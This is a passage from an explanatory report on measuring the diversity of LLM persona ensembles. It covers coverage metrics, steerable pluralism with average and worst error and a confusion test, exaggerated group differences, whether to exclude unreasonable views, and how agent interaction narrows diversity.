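| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty region (smaller is better) |
| KL divergence | How far the group departs from an even spread over the space (smaller is better) |

The researchers combined several metrics because a program can score well on any one of them while still covering the range of human positions poorly. For instance, a few extreme personas can produce a large convex hull with no personas in the middle.

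On ten questionnaires not used in the search, the best program reached a coverage of 0.82. Nemotron Personas, a dataset built to match American demographics, reached 0.73, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity reached 0.65. Personas consisting only of a name reached 0.44. The evolved program reached 0.75 and 0.81 when two other models were used in place of Gemma.

None of the six metrics uses data about people. Coverage here means covering every possible combination of attitudes, including those nobody holds, so the search could have succeeded by generating personas unlike any real person. In one check for this, three language models rated between 93 and 99 percent of 1,000 personas as realistic. This is weak evidence, since a persona can sound plausible without resembling anyone. A better check compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people who had taken a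 Big Five test, which measures five personality traits, including extraversion.

| Method | Within human bounds | Human range covered | KL divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Generator designed by Claude | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Personas from invented memories | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

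The first two columns here measure validity and coverage against real people. The evolved generator scored almost nine points higher on coverage than the next best method, but two points lower on validity. It also matched the human proportions most closely, although nobody had optimised it for that.

### Does broad coverage help match proportions?

*Persona Generators* concludes that broad coverage doesn't conflict with matching human proportions, and that models must overcome their narrow default behaviour before they can match them. Part of this follows from the definition of total variation distance, which can't be smaller than the share of people whose positions are missing from the ensemble. An ensemble therefore has to cover most of a population to match it closely. The two-camp ensemble leaves out 45 percent of residents, and its distance from the town is 0.45, the lowest possible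 with that many left out.

Full coverage doesn't guarantee a good match, however. The upside-down ensemble expresses every position but is 0.60 from the town, further away than the two-camp ensemble. An ensemble that covers fewer positions can also match better than one that covers them all. If the mirror's only agent for "never" changes its answer, the mirror loses that position but stays within 0.05 of the town, while the balanced ensemble has all four positions and is 0.30 away. Spreading agents out improves the match when they start in a tight cluster, as language models' personas tend to, but worsens it once the ensemble is already close to the human distribution.

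Using KL divergence may also have favoured the evolved generator, because this measure can penalise missing positions very heavily. The generator's lead could be smaller under a measure that penalises them less.

The evidence comes from one questionnaire, which measures personality rather than moral or political values. The researchers report no error bars, because repeating the search would have cost too much. They also don't report how much of the human range a second group of 100 people would cover, so we can't tell whether 62.9 percent is close to what real people would achieve or far below it. The generator takes a questionnaire's axes as input, which gives it an advantage over demographic personas that weren't written with those traits in mind.

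Some of the evolved personas' descriptions include their own scores. One describes a former union electrician and puts his sense of threat from AI at 0.91, so his answers to questions about that threat mostly repeat his instructions. But the evolved personas also varied more outside the questionnaires. In simulated arguments after a car crash, they ranged from caring to furious, while personas from other methods stayed polite and cooperative.

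*Persona Generators* also suggests that a designer can resample a broad population to match any proportions. As with unequal weights, the designer needs to know the human proportions, and a match on one question may not hold on another. Resampling can't add people who are missing from the ensemble. On the Big Five test, the evolved personas missed more than a third of the human range.

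## Diversity available on request: steerable pluralism for a whole system

A designer who finds a view missing from an ensemble can ask the system for an agent that holds it. The measures so far ignore this because they score only the agents already answering. If twenty agents all want to close the town centre at weekends, they show no diversity on that question, but the same system might, on request, supply a convincing opponent of any closure. The diversity a system shows and the diversity it could supply therefore need separate scores.

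### Average error and worst error

Sorensen and colleagues define steerable pluralism relative to a set of attributes A. An attribute can be a group of people, a school of thought or a single value. To extend the definition to a system, let P_a be the answer distribution of the agent that the system supplies on a request for attribute a, and P_H^a the distribution among people with that attribute. The error for a is

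e(a) = D(P_a, P_H^a)

where D is a distance such as total variation, averaged over the questions. The system is steerable over A, within a tolerance t, if e(a) is at most t for every attribute in A. It makes no difference whether the system changes a prompt or switches to another backbone to produce the agent.

Suppose one system has an error of 0.05 for nine groups and 0.60 for a tenth, while another has an error of 0.12 for all ten. The first has the better average, 0.105, but is useless to anyone who needs the tenth group. The worst error shows this problem, but it doesn't distinguish the first system from one with an error of 0.60 for every group, so an evaluator needs both figures. A developer can lower the average by adding easy groups and the worst error by dropping the hardest group, so the list of groups should be fixed before the test.

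Real models can rank differently on average error and worst error. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares people's answers to a moral questionnaire with those of six models prompted to answer as people from various countries. The smaller of two Qwen 2.5 models has a lower average error across eight European and African countries than the larger one (0.75 against 0.88), but a slightly higher worst error (1.42, for Egypt, against 1.39, for Ireland). The largest Mistral model has the lowest average error, 0.62, but its error for Ireland is more than twice that.

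The average error can also stay the same while errors shift from one subgroup to another. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that adding demographic details to the prompt did not consistently improve results overall but could cause such shifts. Results were least stable for small subgroups, so a high error for the worst subgroup may partly reflect a small human sample.

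Steerability may also depend on how the request is worded, so the test should use the wordings that real users would choose. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common prompt formats, which combine ways of assigning a role with ways of signalling a group, such as a description or just a surname. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) distinguishes telling a model that its user comes from a country, asking it to answer as someone from there, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer.

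### A confusion test

An agent that changes its answers on request has not necessarily become more like the group. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing it with the unsteered model, whose answer distribution is P_0:

improvement = D(P_0, P_H^a) − D(P_a, P_H^a)

A positive result means steering brought the model closer to the group. In Williams and colleagues' study, persona prompts moved the model closer to every group except liberals.

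Even an agent that gets closer to its own group may resemble another group more. A confusion test checks for this. The agent steered to group a passes if it lies nearer to group a than to any other group b:

D(P_a, P_H^a) < D(P_a, P_H^b)

Suppose 80 percent of the town's cyclists, 50 percent of its parents and 20 percent of its shopkeepers support some kind of closure. The unsteered agent says yes 60 percent of the time. On a yes/no question, total variation distance is the difference between the two percentages of yes answers.

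| Agent steered to | Agent says yes | Distance to cyclists | Distance to parents | Distance to shopkeepers | Nearest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 90% | 10 | 40 | 70 | Cyclists |
| Parents | 70% | 10 | 20 | 50 | Cyclists |
| Shopkeepers | 45% | 35 | 5 | 25 | Parents |

Steering changed every agent's answers, and the three are in the right order. It also lowered the average error from 23 to 18 points and the worst error from 40 to 25. But two of the three agents fail. The parents' agent moved away from parents. The shopkeepers' agent moved 15 points towards shopkeepers, a clear improvement by Wu and Bodhwani's measure, but someone who consulted it would still mostly hear what parents think.

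An agent is certain to pass if its error is less than half the distance from its group to the nearest other group. The test is therefore easy for groups that disagree strongly and almost impossible for groups that hardly differ. An evaluator should first split each group of human respondents in half and check whether each half lies nearest to the other half of its own group. If the halves often fail, the groups are too similar for the test to be meaningful.

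*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) reports a real case of confusion between countries, though in the cultural content of text rather than in survey answers. The researchers steered a model with a vector for each country and checked which country its text seemed to come from. At moderate strength, the Ghana vector produced text that seemed Nigerian about as often as Ghanaian (39.1 and 38.6 percent). At a higher strength, the Nigerian share fell to 15 percent.

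*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) made a harsher comparison with survey answers. In two experiments, steered models' answers were on average 6.14 and 1.94 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. Respondents from another country would therefore have represented a country better than a model told to answer as its people. The models tested are now old, but few later studies include this comparison, and it is worth repeating.

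### Agents that barely move, or move the wrong way

Whether steering changes an agent's values can depend on the model and the method. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far each model's value scores were from those of people in a target country. A basic prompt for Denmark left Llama's distance unchanged at 1.71 and reduced Gemma's from 2.14 to 1.90. A more advanced prompt reduced Gemma's distance to 1.19 but Llama's only to 1.68, while one of the paper's hybrid methods reduced Llama's to 1.30. A model that doesn't respond to a prompt may therefore still be steerable by other methods, though this doesn't help users who can only use prompts.

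More often, the agent moves in the right direction but not far enough. *Jury Duty* (2026) tested models that judge culturally ambiguous images. Their average error was 1.09 when the persona and the image came from different cultures, and it fell to 0.81 when the cultures matched. The cultural label accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and adding detail or changing the language of the prompt made hardly any difference.

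Fine-tuning can make agents less responsive, as Zhang and colleagues found. They suspect that tuning confines cultural information to a small part of the model's internal activity.

Agents can also reverse the differences between groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared personas with a Korean survey in 110 pairs of groups. The personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 cases and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. They did no better on the 39 differences of more than five points, getting 14 right and 19 wrong.

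*Necessary for What?* (2026) suggests that reversals are more likely for attitudes than for circumstances. Its language models preserved differences in people's circumstances, which follow closely from income, age and education, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes. The largest errors concerned religion in one survey and ethnic origin in another. A reference model trained on respondents' answers reversed none of these differences, so the reversals probably came from associations in the language models' training text.

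### Agents that exaggerate

Some labels affect models' answers too much. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5 percent for people and up to 67 percent for a model.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found the same pattern in late 2026. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.39 to 2.23 times the human gap, while the spread within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the human spread. GPT-6.1-Sol's results were the most extreme, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

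*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) offers one possible explanation, which is that surveys record what people think but not how much they care. A persona turns each recorded answer into an instruction, so a persona based on a lukewarm Republican acts like a Republican on every topic. The paper suggests that personas built from interviews, in which people bring up what matters to them, may reduce the problem.

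Exaggerating the differences between groups raises measured diversity but lowers fidelity. The real cyclists, parents and shopkeepers are 40 points apart on average. If their agents say yes 75, 50 and 25 percent of the time, the agents are 33 points apart on average, with an average error of 3 points. If the agents say yes 100, 50 and 0 percent of the time, they are 67 points apart, with an average error of 13 points. Both sets of agents pass the confusion test, which detects agents that answer like the wrong group but not agents that exaggerate their own group's views.

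Chae and colleagues measure this by taking the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's answers and the average of all the countries, averaging the results over countries and questions, and dividing by the same figure for people. A score below 100 percent means flattening, and one above it means caricature. The percentages look more dramatic than the differences they describe, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a country's deviation from the average. When they multiplied the real deviations by 1.5, the score rose to between 231 and 254 percent. By this rule of thumb, the scores of 184 to 501 percent for their one-line prompts mean differences 1.4 to 2.2 times the human size, almost exactly the range of the exaggerated party gap.

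Their most detailed personas showed the opposite pattern, scoring 14 to 59 percent, even though they had the lowest Jensen–Shannon error in six of eight comparisons. Adding detail is therefore not a simple fix for caricature. The score also would not change if the cyclists' and shopkeepers' agents swapped answers, but the confusion test would detect the swap.

Agents also need testing on questions where the groups agree. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models with personas predicted answers better on questions that divide people than on questions where most people agree. Models without personas showed the opposite pattern. A persona may lead the model to produce disagreement where there is none, so Wu and Bodhwani want steering to leave answers largely unchanged on questions where the groups agree.

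### Modular Pluralism and its successors

A designer can give each group its own model instead of asking one model to play every group. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) fine-tuned six copies of a small Mistral model on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each of these community models writes a comment on the user's question. To steer the system, a larger main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on it. For the other two kinds of pluralism, the main model can summarise all the comments, or it can produce a separate answer distribution from each one, which the system then averages with population weights.

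In one steering test, ChatGPT had to say whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. With the community models, its accuracy, averaged over the three categories, rose from 53.9 to 68.7 percent. In another test, it had to give the most common survey answer of an American demographic group, and accuracy rose only from 53.1 to 56.4 percent. The design's main attraction is that it is easy to extend. Adding a model trained on Asian cultural texts brought the system's answers 5.2 percent closer to those of Asian countries, and adding one trained on African cultural texts brought them 6.7 percent closer to those of African countries. Neither addition made the system's answers for other countries worse.

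Later work has found limits to Modular Pluralism. On the health questions in *VITAL* (2025), simply prompting a model to be pluralistic worked better overall, partly because the community models' comments missed relevant views, though Modular Pluralism did relatively better at steering. Other researchers have changed the components. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) organises them by role, and *VISPA* (2026) selects and activates values automatically. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning steers considerably better than Modular Pluralism where labelled examples exist. Without those examples, reinforcement learning offers no advantage, whereas Modular Pluralism still works.

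A group's own words may be the most useful thing to add to a prompt. In *STEER-BENCH* (2025), nearly all models reflected an online community's views better when given examples of its responses on the same topic. However, GPT-4o generated the answer key from the community's data, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with GPT-4o's interpretation of the community.

### Who chooses the attributes?

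A system can be perfectly steerable toward every group on its list even if the list leaves out half the population. Wu and Bodhwani observe that modular systems only move the coverage problem to an earlier stage, because no weighting of the components can represent a group that has no component. Feng and colleagues' original six models drew mostly on American sources, and the system's match with national survey answers improved by 25.8 percent for the United States but only 9.3 percent for Nigeria.

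Developers usually write the list, and they may have to disallow some attributes. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that most users have little influence over a model's design, and that even the people who label its training data often apply values chosen by a manager or client. They want users and other affected people to take part at every stage. For a steerable system, that could mean letting people name the groups they belong to and judge the agents meant to represent them. This would make the list longer and harder to test, but a developer working alone is unlikely to notice which groups are missing.

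### Mixed identities

People belong to several groups at once, so Sorensen and colleagues allow an attribute to be a set, such as "woman, over 60, Catholic". But five characteristics with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so a survey of 1,000 people has fewer than one respondent per combination on average. A designer can't simply add up the separate effects of each characteristic either, because they can interact. If age changes men's opinions a lot and women's hardly at all, we can't infer how an agent for women over 60 should answer from accurate agents for "women" and "over 60".

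There is little evidence on steering toward combinations of characteristics. Williams and colleagues tested only one characteristic at a time, as did *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, which warns that this may understate the difficulty. The steering step in Modular Pluralism picks only one community's comment, even when the request names two. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) tested combinations, but of moral and preference attributes rather than social groups. Its unsteered models matched the targets about as well as random choice did, and they matched targets with high moral scores better than those with low ones.

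Wu and Bodhwani suggest estimating a rare combination partly from the larger groups that contain it, and testing agents on combinations that are new to the system. Even so, people's disagreements may not follow demographic lines. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) grouped real respondents by how similar their answers were, grouped them again by the answers that personas predicted for them, and found little agreement between the two groupings.

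### Does an unused capacity count as diversity?

The argument for counting diversity that is available on request is that many users want one perspective at a time. A balanced panel doesn't help a writer who needs a devout character, and a ministry that never planned to consult fishermen may have to do so next year. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model that can't be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it.

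The argument against counting this capacity as diversity is that a view affects a discussion only if somebody expresses it. Users have to suspect that an objection exists before they can request it, and those who would gain most from hearing it may be the least likely to ask. Counting capacity would also make a single agent as diverse as any group if it could express all of the group's views.

The diversity of the answers people receive depends heavily on how often they request alternatives to the default. Suppose a system can represent all four positions on the town's question but answers "at weekends" by default. If 94 percent of users accept the default and 2 percent request each of the other positions, the answers people receive have an effective number (at q = 1) of 1.34, although the system could supply 4. The lower figure better describes the system's diversity, while the higher one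 describes its flexibility.

The organiser of a deliberation can close the gap by requesting an agent for every listed group before the discussion starts. This turns the capacity into ordinary diversity, which the organiser can measure as in any other ensemble.

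## Whether to represent the full range of human values or a bounded part

An organiser who requests an agent for every group in a society will eventually reach a group that wants, for example, to take the vote away from women. The organiser can include those people in proportion to their numbers or limit the ensemble to a bounded part of the human value distribution. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists average opinion, expert judgement, democratic consensus, fundamental rights and the interests of the most vulnerable as rival standards for a model. It argues that moral alignment needs some procedure for distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. Mirroring everyone is appealing partly because the designer doesn't need such a procedure.

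### The case for mirroring everyone

The simplest argument for mirroring the whole population is that a developer who leaves out a twentieth of a town's residents can't truthfully say that the ensemble represents the town. The developer could truthfully make a narrower claim, for example that it represents residents who accept equal rights for women. Defenders of mirroring can answer that a councillor who hears that the simulated town was unanimous may never see that qualification. This is a good reason to put the qualification next to the score, but it doesn't show that the exclusion was wrong.

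Another argument is that designers lack the standing to remove anyone. John Rawls (1997) argued in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that people exercise political power properly only if they reasonably think other citizens could reasonably accept their reasons. A developer who removes a group from an ensemble has usually not considered what its members could accept. A developer isn't a state, however, and leaving a view out of a simulation stops nobody from holding it. This reply fails if a council consults the simulation instead of its residents, because those whose views were left out then have no say in a decision that binds them.

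Mirroring a population's values doesn't settle whether designers have standing to decide which values count, because somebody still has to choose the population. Ziems and colleagues note that pluralistic methods either define which perspectives are "in bounds" or follow what appears to be public opinion. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) adds that a model aligned with "aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever preferences the developer happened to sample with its annotation budget. So if designers lack standing, someone else should make the choice, whether or not the resulting system mirrors a population.

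Simulations that omit ugly views can also mislead their users. A council that wants to know how residents will react to a refugee hostel needs to hear the hostile reactions most of all, and language models already tend to soften them. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) compared three models' answers as 5,441 simulated Americans with a 2020 election survey. Nine of the ten questions had one answer that was more socially acceptable than the others, such as raising government spending on health insurance for people who can't afford it. All three models leaned towards the acceptable answers, by an average of 0.117 to 0.224 on a scale where 0 means no lean and 1 is the largest possible.

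On all nine questions the acceptable answer was also the more left-wing one, so the lean may be partly political. The lean wasn't uniform, since the larger of two Llama models supported gay marriage less often than people did. Neutral wording and asking what "this respondent" would think brought two models closer to the human answers on average but moved the third further away.

Models also play bad characters less convincingly than good ones. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, while another language model deducted points for anything out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The researchers attribute the drop to safety training. The training data might instead have contained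 too few villains, who made up only 2.6 percent of the characters in the paper's full dataset, but that wouldn't explain the drop for egoists, who were more common than paragons. Since selfish people are common in real populations too, a designer who asks for the full range of human values may get a bounded part of it without knowing where the bounds are.

Disclosing an omission, as a defender of bounds might suggest, would probably not let a council allow for it. The council would need to know how many people hold the missing view and what they would say, and it presumably ran the simulation because it didn't know. A standard correction is also unlikely to work. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites a finding by Boelaert and colleagues that the groups models favour vary arbitrarily by model and topic.

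### The case for bounds

A view isn't right just because many people hold it. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They also cite survey data from Iraq and Lebanon, where fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. They conclude that AI should meet fixed minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the local majority prefers.

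However, including a view in a group of agents that mirrors a population doesn't mean endorsing it, just as counting smokers doesn't mean recommending smoking. Kazeev and Phan reply that people also use AI for advice and practical help, and that a system which helps users adapt to "hiring as locally practiced" will help to reproduce nepotism. Their argument is convincing for assistants and advisers, but much less so for a simulated survey, which is meant to report how common each view is.

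Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) point out in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that agents can act on views as well as express them, so designers need explicit limits on which perspectives a system voices, gives weight to and acts on. Limiting actions but not views is hard when an ensemble votes, because expressing a view can then be an action. For example, an agent that says refugees should get no housing is also acting on that view if its vote counts towards the housing budget.

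Matching human proportions also means repeating harmful opinions, as Sorensen and colleagues note. If 3 percent of a population hold a hateful view, a proportional system that answers the relevant question a million times will express it about 30,000 times. Members of the targeted group may want to know how common the view is, as supporters of mirroring can point out, but they could learn that from a single figure. Survey shares also measure how many people hold a view, not how often they voice it. Many people keep their prejudices to themselves, so a proportional system could express those prejudices more often than the people who hold them do.

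### What makes a view reasonable

Most proposals for limiting the range of values would keep "reasonable" views and exclude the rest. Even *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which recommends that models bring disagreements into the open, recommends this for cases where a user's opinion conflicts with available evidence or with other reasonable views.

Rawls uses the term "reasonable pluralism" for the fact that free institutions normally lead people to conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. A reasonable doctrine accepts constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law. Reasonable citizens regard one another as free and equal, offer fair terms of cooperation, and keep to those terms if others do, even when this goes against their own interests. Under his criterion of reciprocity, they must also think it at least reasonable for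 others to accept the terms as free and equal citizens, without being dominated or manipulated. Slavery, religious persecution and denying women the vote fail this test. Rawls acknowledges that every society also contains unreasonable doctrines, so a group of agents that represented the full range of a population's values would include more than the pluralism he defends.

Sorensen and colleagues instead count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Designers may add restrictions, for safety for instance. Suppose a sect that makes up a thousandth of the population follows strict rules but respects everyone else's rights. Rawls would count its doctrine as reasonable, but it has too few followers to be a significant swath. If 30 percent of people wanted to deny women the vote, that view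 would qualify under Sorensen and colleagues' definition unless a designer excluded it, while Rawls would reject it however many people held it.

Rawls's test is hard to apply to an ensemble because it concerns the reasons people have for imposing rules on one another, and survey answers don't record reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, nearly all defenders of this approach assume that much deep disagreement comes from the normal use of human reason, not simply from prejudice or self-interest. But one resident may oppose the refugee hostel because of its fire exits and another because he hates refugees, and both would give the same survey answer.

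Rawls also limits his requirements on political argument to judges, officials and candidates for office. They don't apply to the media or to discussion in civil society, where he wants full and open debate. An ensemble that allocates a public budget resembles a group of officials, so his requirements fit it fairly well. A simulated survey is closer to ordinary public discussion, so using Rawls to remove views from it would extend his requirements beyond the settings he meant them for.

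### False balance

False balance means presenting views as though they had similar support when they do not. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a system that tries to present every reasonable answer risks false balance if its designers define "reasonable" badly. They suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this.

The charge of false balance is about how much weight a view gets, so it doesn't justify excluding the view altogether. If a reader thinks the panel shows how common each opinion is, the balanced ensemble's five agents for "never" create false balance, but the mirror's single agent does not. In a discussion, that single agent may still take up as much time as any other, so the organiser should tell readers how many residents each agent stands for.

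Exclusion can produce the opposite error, a false consensus. Under the scoring guide in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), reviewers should fail answers that ignore opposing mainstream perspectives without good reason, but two or more mainstream viewpoints are enough. An answer about the town centre that presented only "every day" and "at weekends" could pass, although 20 percent of residents want something else.

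### Four ways to draw the line

A minimum share of support is the easiest rule to automate, but it can exclude a view that most members of a small group hold. Suppose a town of 10,000 has a religious minority of 400 people who rest on Saturdays, and 320 of them and 96 other residents want to move the Saturday market to another day. These 416 people are 4.2 percent of the town, so a 5 percent threshold would exclude their view even though 80 percent of the minority hold it.

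The same thing can happen between countries. A view held by everyone in New Zealand and nobody in Brazil, China, Mexico or Nigeria would have 0.3 percent support in a population-weighted pool of the five countries. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a response acceptable to a majority may systematically fail a minority.

The designer could instead keep any view held by at least 5 percent of at least one group. That keeps the minority's view, but it makes the result depend on how the designer defines the groups. Almost any view, including a hateful one, has majority support in some club, so it would be kept if clubs counted as groups. Sampling error also affects which views are kept. Exactly 5 percent of the town want the centre never to close, so that view would miss the threshold in almost half of all random samples of 1,000 people.

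Another approach is to ask judges which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling the public. This is better than counting supporters because people can find a request reasonable without sharing it. The other residents might well accept the minority's wish to move the market, but under this approach the minority depends on the majority's goodwill.

Experts could instead judge which views to keep, though Sorensen and colleagues doubt that this would scale. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds that a method of aligning models through example cases fails to cover the full range of perspectives because experts decide how the cases vary. It proposes generating the cases from principles that the public helped choose. Bao and colleagues' definition of legitimate stakeholders, which covers groups whose welfare, rights, authority or duties a decision materially affects, could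 help select the judges. People with ugly opinions still count as stakeholders, so the definition determines who takes part but not which views to keep.

Rights-based exclusions don't depend on how popular a view is. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) would draw boundaries around claims that deny others equal standing, erase legally protected rights, enable targeted harm or turn participation into harassment. This would exclude the view of the 30 percent who would deny women the vote, but not views about the Saturday market. It works less well where both sides claim a right, as they do on abortion.

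Kazeev and Phan try to avoid such disputes by tying each part of their floor to an external benchmark, such as reality for accuracy. They grant that any defence of the floor belongs to a tradition, but reply that these benchmarks don't shift with public opinion. But their floor may exclude less than they want. They treat a value as a legitimate trade-off if no external benchmark settles the matter and neither side requires a breach of the floor, and they say values about gender roles have no such benchmark. So someone who honestly believes wives should obey their husbands, and breaks no law, would seem to pass. To exclude that view, they would need a principle of equal rights, which their floor doesn't contain.

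The designer can also limit what agents do without limiting their views. Bao and colleagues want hard constraints on safety, legality and privacy to rule out some options before a system weighs the rest. The agents could then say anything about the refugee hostel, but the budget vote would not include an option to house only one religion. Ratto and colleagues suggest a middle course in which a harmful perspective is still considered as a risk or an objection but does not have equal standing in the deliberation. Limits on actions preserve the measured distribution of views, but they don't prevent harm from speech itself, such as harassment.

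The table applies the four methods to three views. The 8 percent in the second row is invented.

| View | 5% support threshold | Judges | Rights-based exclusion | Limits on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the Saturday market (4.2%) | Excluded | Depends on the judges | Kept | Kept |
| Women should not vote (8%) | Kept | Depends on the judges | Excluded | Kept, but agents can't act on it |
| Never close the centre (5%) | Kept, just | Probably kept | Kept | Kept |

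A rights-based rule combined with limits on actions handles these cases best. Whatever the rule, the designer should record each exclusion. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* says the record should include the excluded claim, the rights or safety reason for excluding it, the person or body that decided, any dissent that is safe to preserve, and a route for appeal or revision. It also warns that consulting people is different from giving them a veto or a right to a reply. The paper has no evidence yet that its wider framework improves decisions, but such a record takes little effort to keep and lets outsiders challenge an exclusion.

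### The cost of a bounded reference

A designer who excludes some positions needs a new reference distribution for scoring the ensemble. Let B be the set of excluded positions and ε the share of people who hold one of them. The bounded reference drops those positions and rescales the rest so that they again sum to 1:

P_B(y) = 0 if y is in B

P_B(y) = P_H(y) / (1 − ε) otherwise

The total variation distance between this reference and the full population is exactly ε. The excluded positions together lose ε. The remaining positions summed to 1 − ε before and sum to 1 afterwards, so together they gain ε, and none of them shrinks. Half the sum of these changes is the total variation:

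TV(P_B, P_H) = ½(ε + ε) = ε

If the designer drops "never", the other three shares in the town rise from 50, 30 and 15 percent to 52.6, 31.6 and 15.8 percent. "Never" loses 0.05 and the other three gain 0.05 in total, so the distance is 0.05.

A bounded reference can make a group of agents look closer to the population than it is. If we remove the mirror's one agent for "never", the remaining 19 agents score a perfect 0 against the bounded reference, although they are 0.05 from the town. The complete mirror matches the town exactly but scores 0.05. Its agent for "never" also lowers its validity, because the bounded reference doesn't count that view as one of the population's positions.

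Anyone who publishes a score against a bounded reference should therefore publish the excluded share with it, for example "distance 0, excluded share 0.05". Readers can add the two figures to get an upper limit on the ensemble's distance from the whole population. If the limits apply only to actions, the excluded share is zero.

The excluded share doesn't show whose views are left out. Dropping the view about the Saturday market gives an excluded share of 0.042 for the whole town but 0.80 for the religious minority, so the designer should also report the largest excluded share in any group. An average over questions also doesn't show how many people an exclusion affects. If ten questions each exclude an unrelated 5 percent of answers, the average excluded share is 0.05, but 40 percent of people have at least one answer missing.

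It also doesn't show how the exclusion changes the overall result. Without "never", the town's average position moves from 1.75 to 1.63, so residents seem keener on closing the centre than they are. The figure is the same whether the excluded 5 percent are bigots or shopkeepers worried about their income, so the designer also has to give the reason for the exclusion.

Finally, the excluded share counts only the exclusions the designer declares. If the backbone model can't convincingly simulate people with bigoted views, the designer may report a share of zero even though the group lacks those views. Only a comparison with human answers would reveal this omission.

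## What interaction does to diversity

If a backbone model can't convincingly play bigots, an ensemble built on it has a narrower range of values even before its agents interact. Once they start talking, the group can narrow further, split into camps, or settle on a position that no agent held at the start. We can't predict which of these will happen from a diversity score based on agents that answer alone.

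### When to measure

Let x_i(0) be the answer agent i gives alone and x_i(t) its answer after t rounds of exchange. If D is any of the diversity measures, then

compositional diversity = D(x_1(0), …, x_N(0))

emergent diversity = D(x_1(t), …, x_N(t))

Emergent diversity can also refer to the diversity of what the group produces together, such as a budget, a report or a list of rules. Distance between agents can't be measured from a single document, so researchers either count the positions in it or run the group many times and compare the documents. The joint output can be narrow even if no agent has changed its mind. If the two-camp ensemble is still split ten against ten after a debate, its agents' answers are as diverse as before, but any motion it sends to the council contains only one policy.

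An agent's answers also vary by chance, so a difference between x_i(0) and x_i(t) may not come from the exchange. An experiment therefore needs a control group of agents that answer twice without seeing anyone else's answers.

### One start, three endings

Suppose six agents discuss the town's question. Two want to close the centre every day (1), one at weekends (2), none on a few special days (3), and three never (4). The table shows what happens after one round under three sets of rules.

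| Who sees whom | How each agent updates | Final answers | Average distance | Effective number (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the start) | No change | 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 0.58 | 2.75 |
| Everyone sees everyone | Takes the most common answer | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The first three agents see only each other, and so do the last three | Takes the most common answer it sees | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 0.60 | 2 |
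| Everyone sees everyone | Takes the position nearest the average | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1 |

Compositional diversity is the same in every case, so it can't predict how the discussion ends. Emergent scores can also mislead. When the agents talk in two separate rooms, the group loses the view "at weekends", yet the average distance rises slightly because it is higher when a group splits into opposite camps. The two discussions that end in unanimity have identical scores, although one group adopted the most common view and the other a compromise that nobody proposed. A report on emergent diversity should therefore include the final positions as well as a score.

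### Agents that see one another's survey answers

Xu and colleagues tested the simplest form of exchange. Their five national agents used the same backbone model and first answered the survey alone. In each later round, the researchers showed each agent the other four agents' previous answers to a question, labelled by culture, told it that it "may consider" them, and asked the question again. The agents gave no reasons and could not reply to one another.

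Xu and colleagues found that interaction moved their agents closer together. They had asked whether it would push the agents apart, because social identity theory in psychology suggests that contact with outsiders can make people identify more strongly with their own group. They tested backbones from six model families, and every system lost diversity after one round, by an average of 1.27 points on the 100-point scale. Over five rounds, some systems, including the one built on Claude Opus 4.7, stayed at about their first-round level. Many others lost more, with some fluctuation, and none returned to its starting score.

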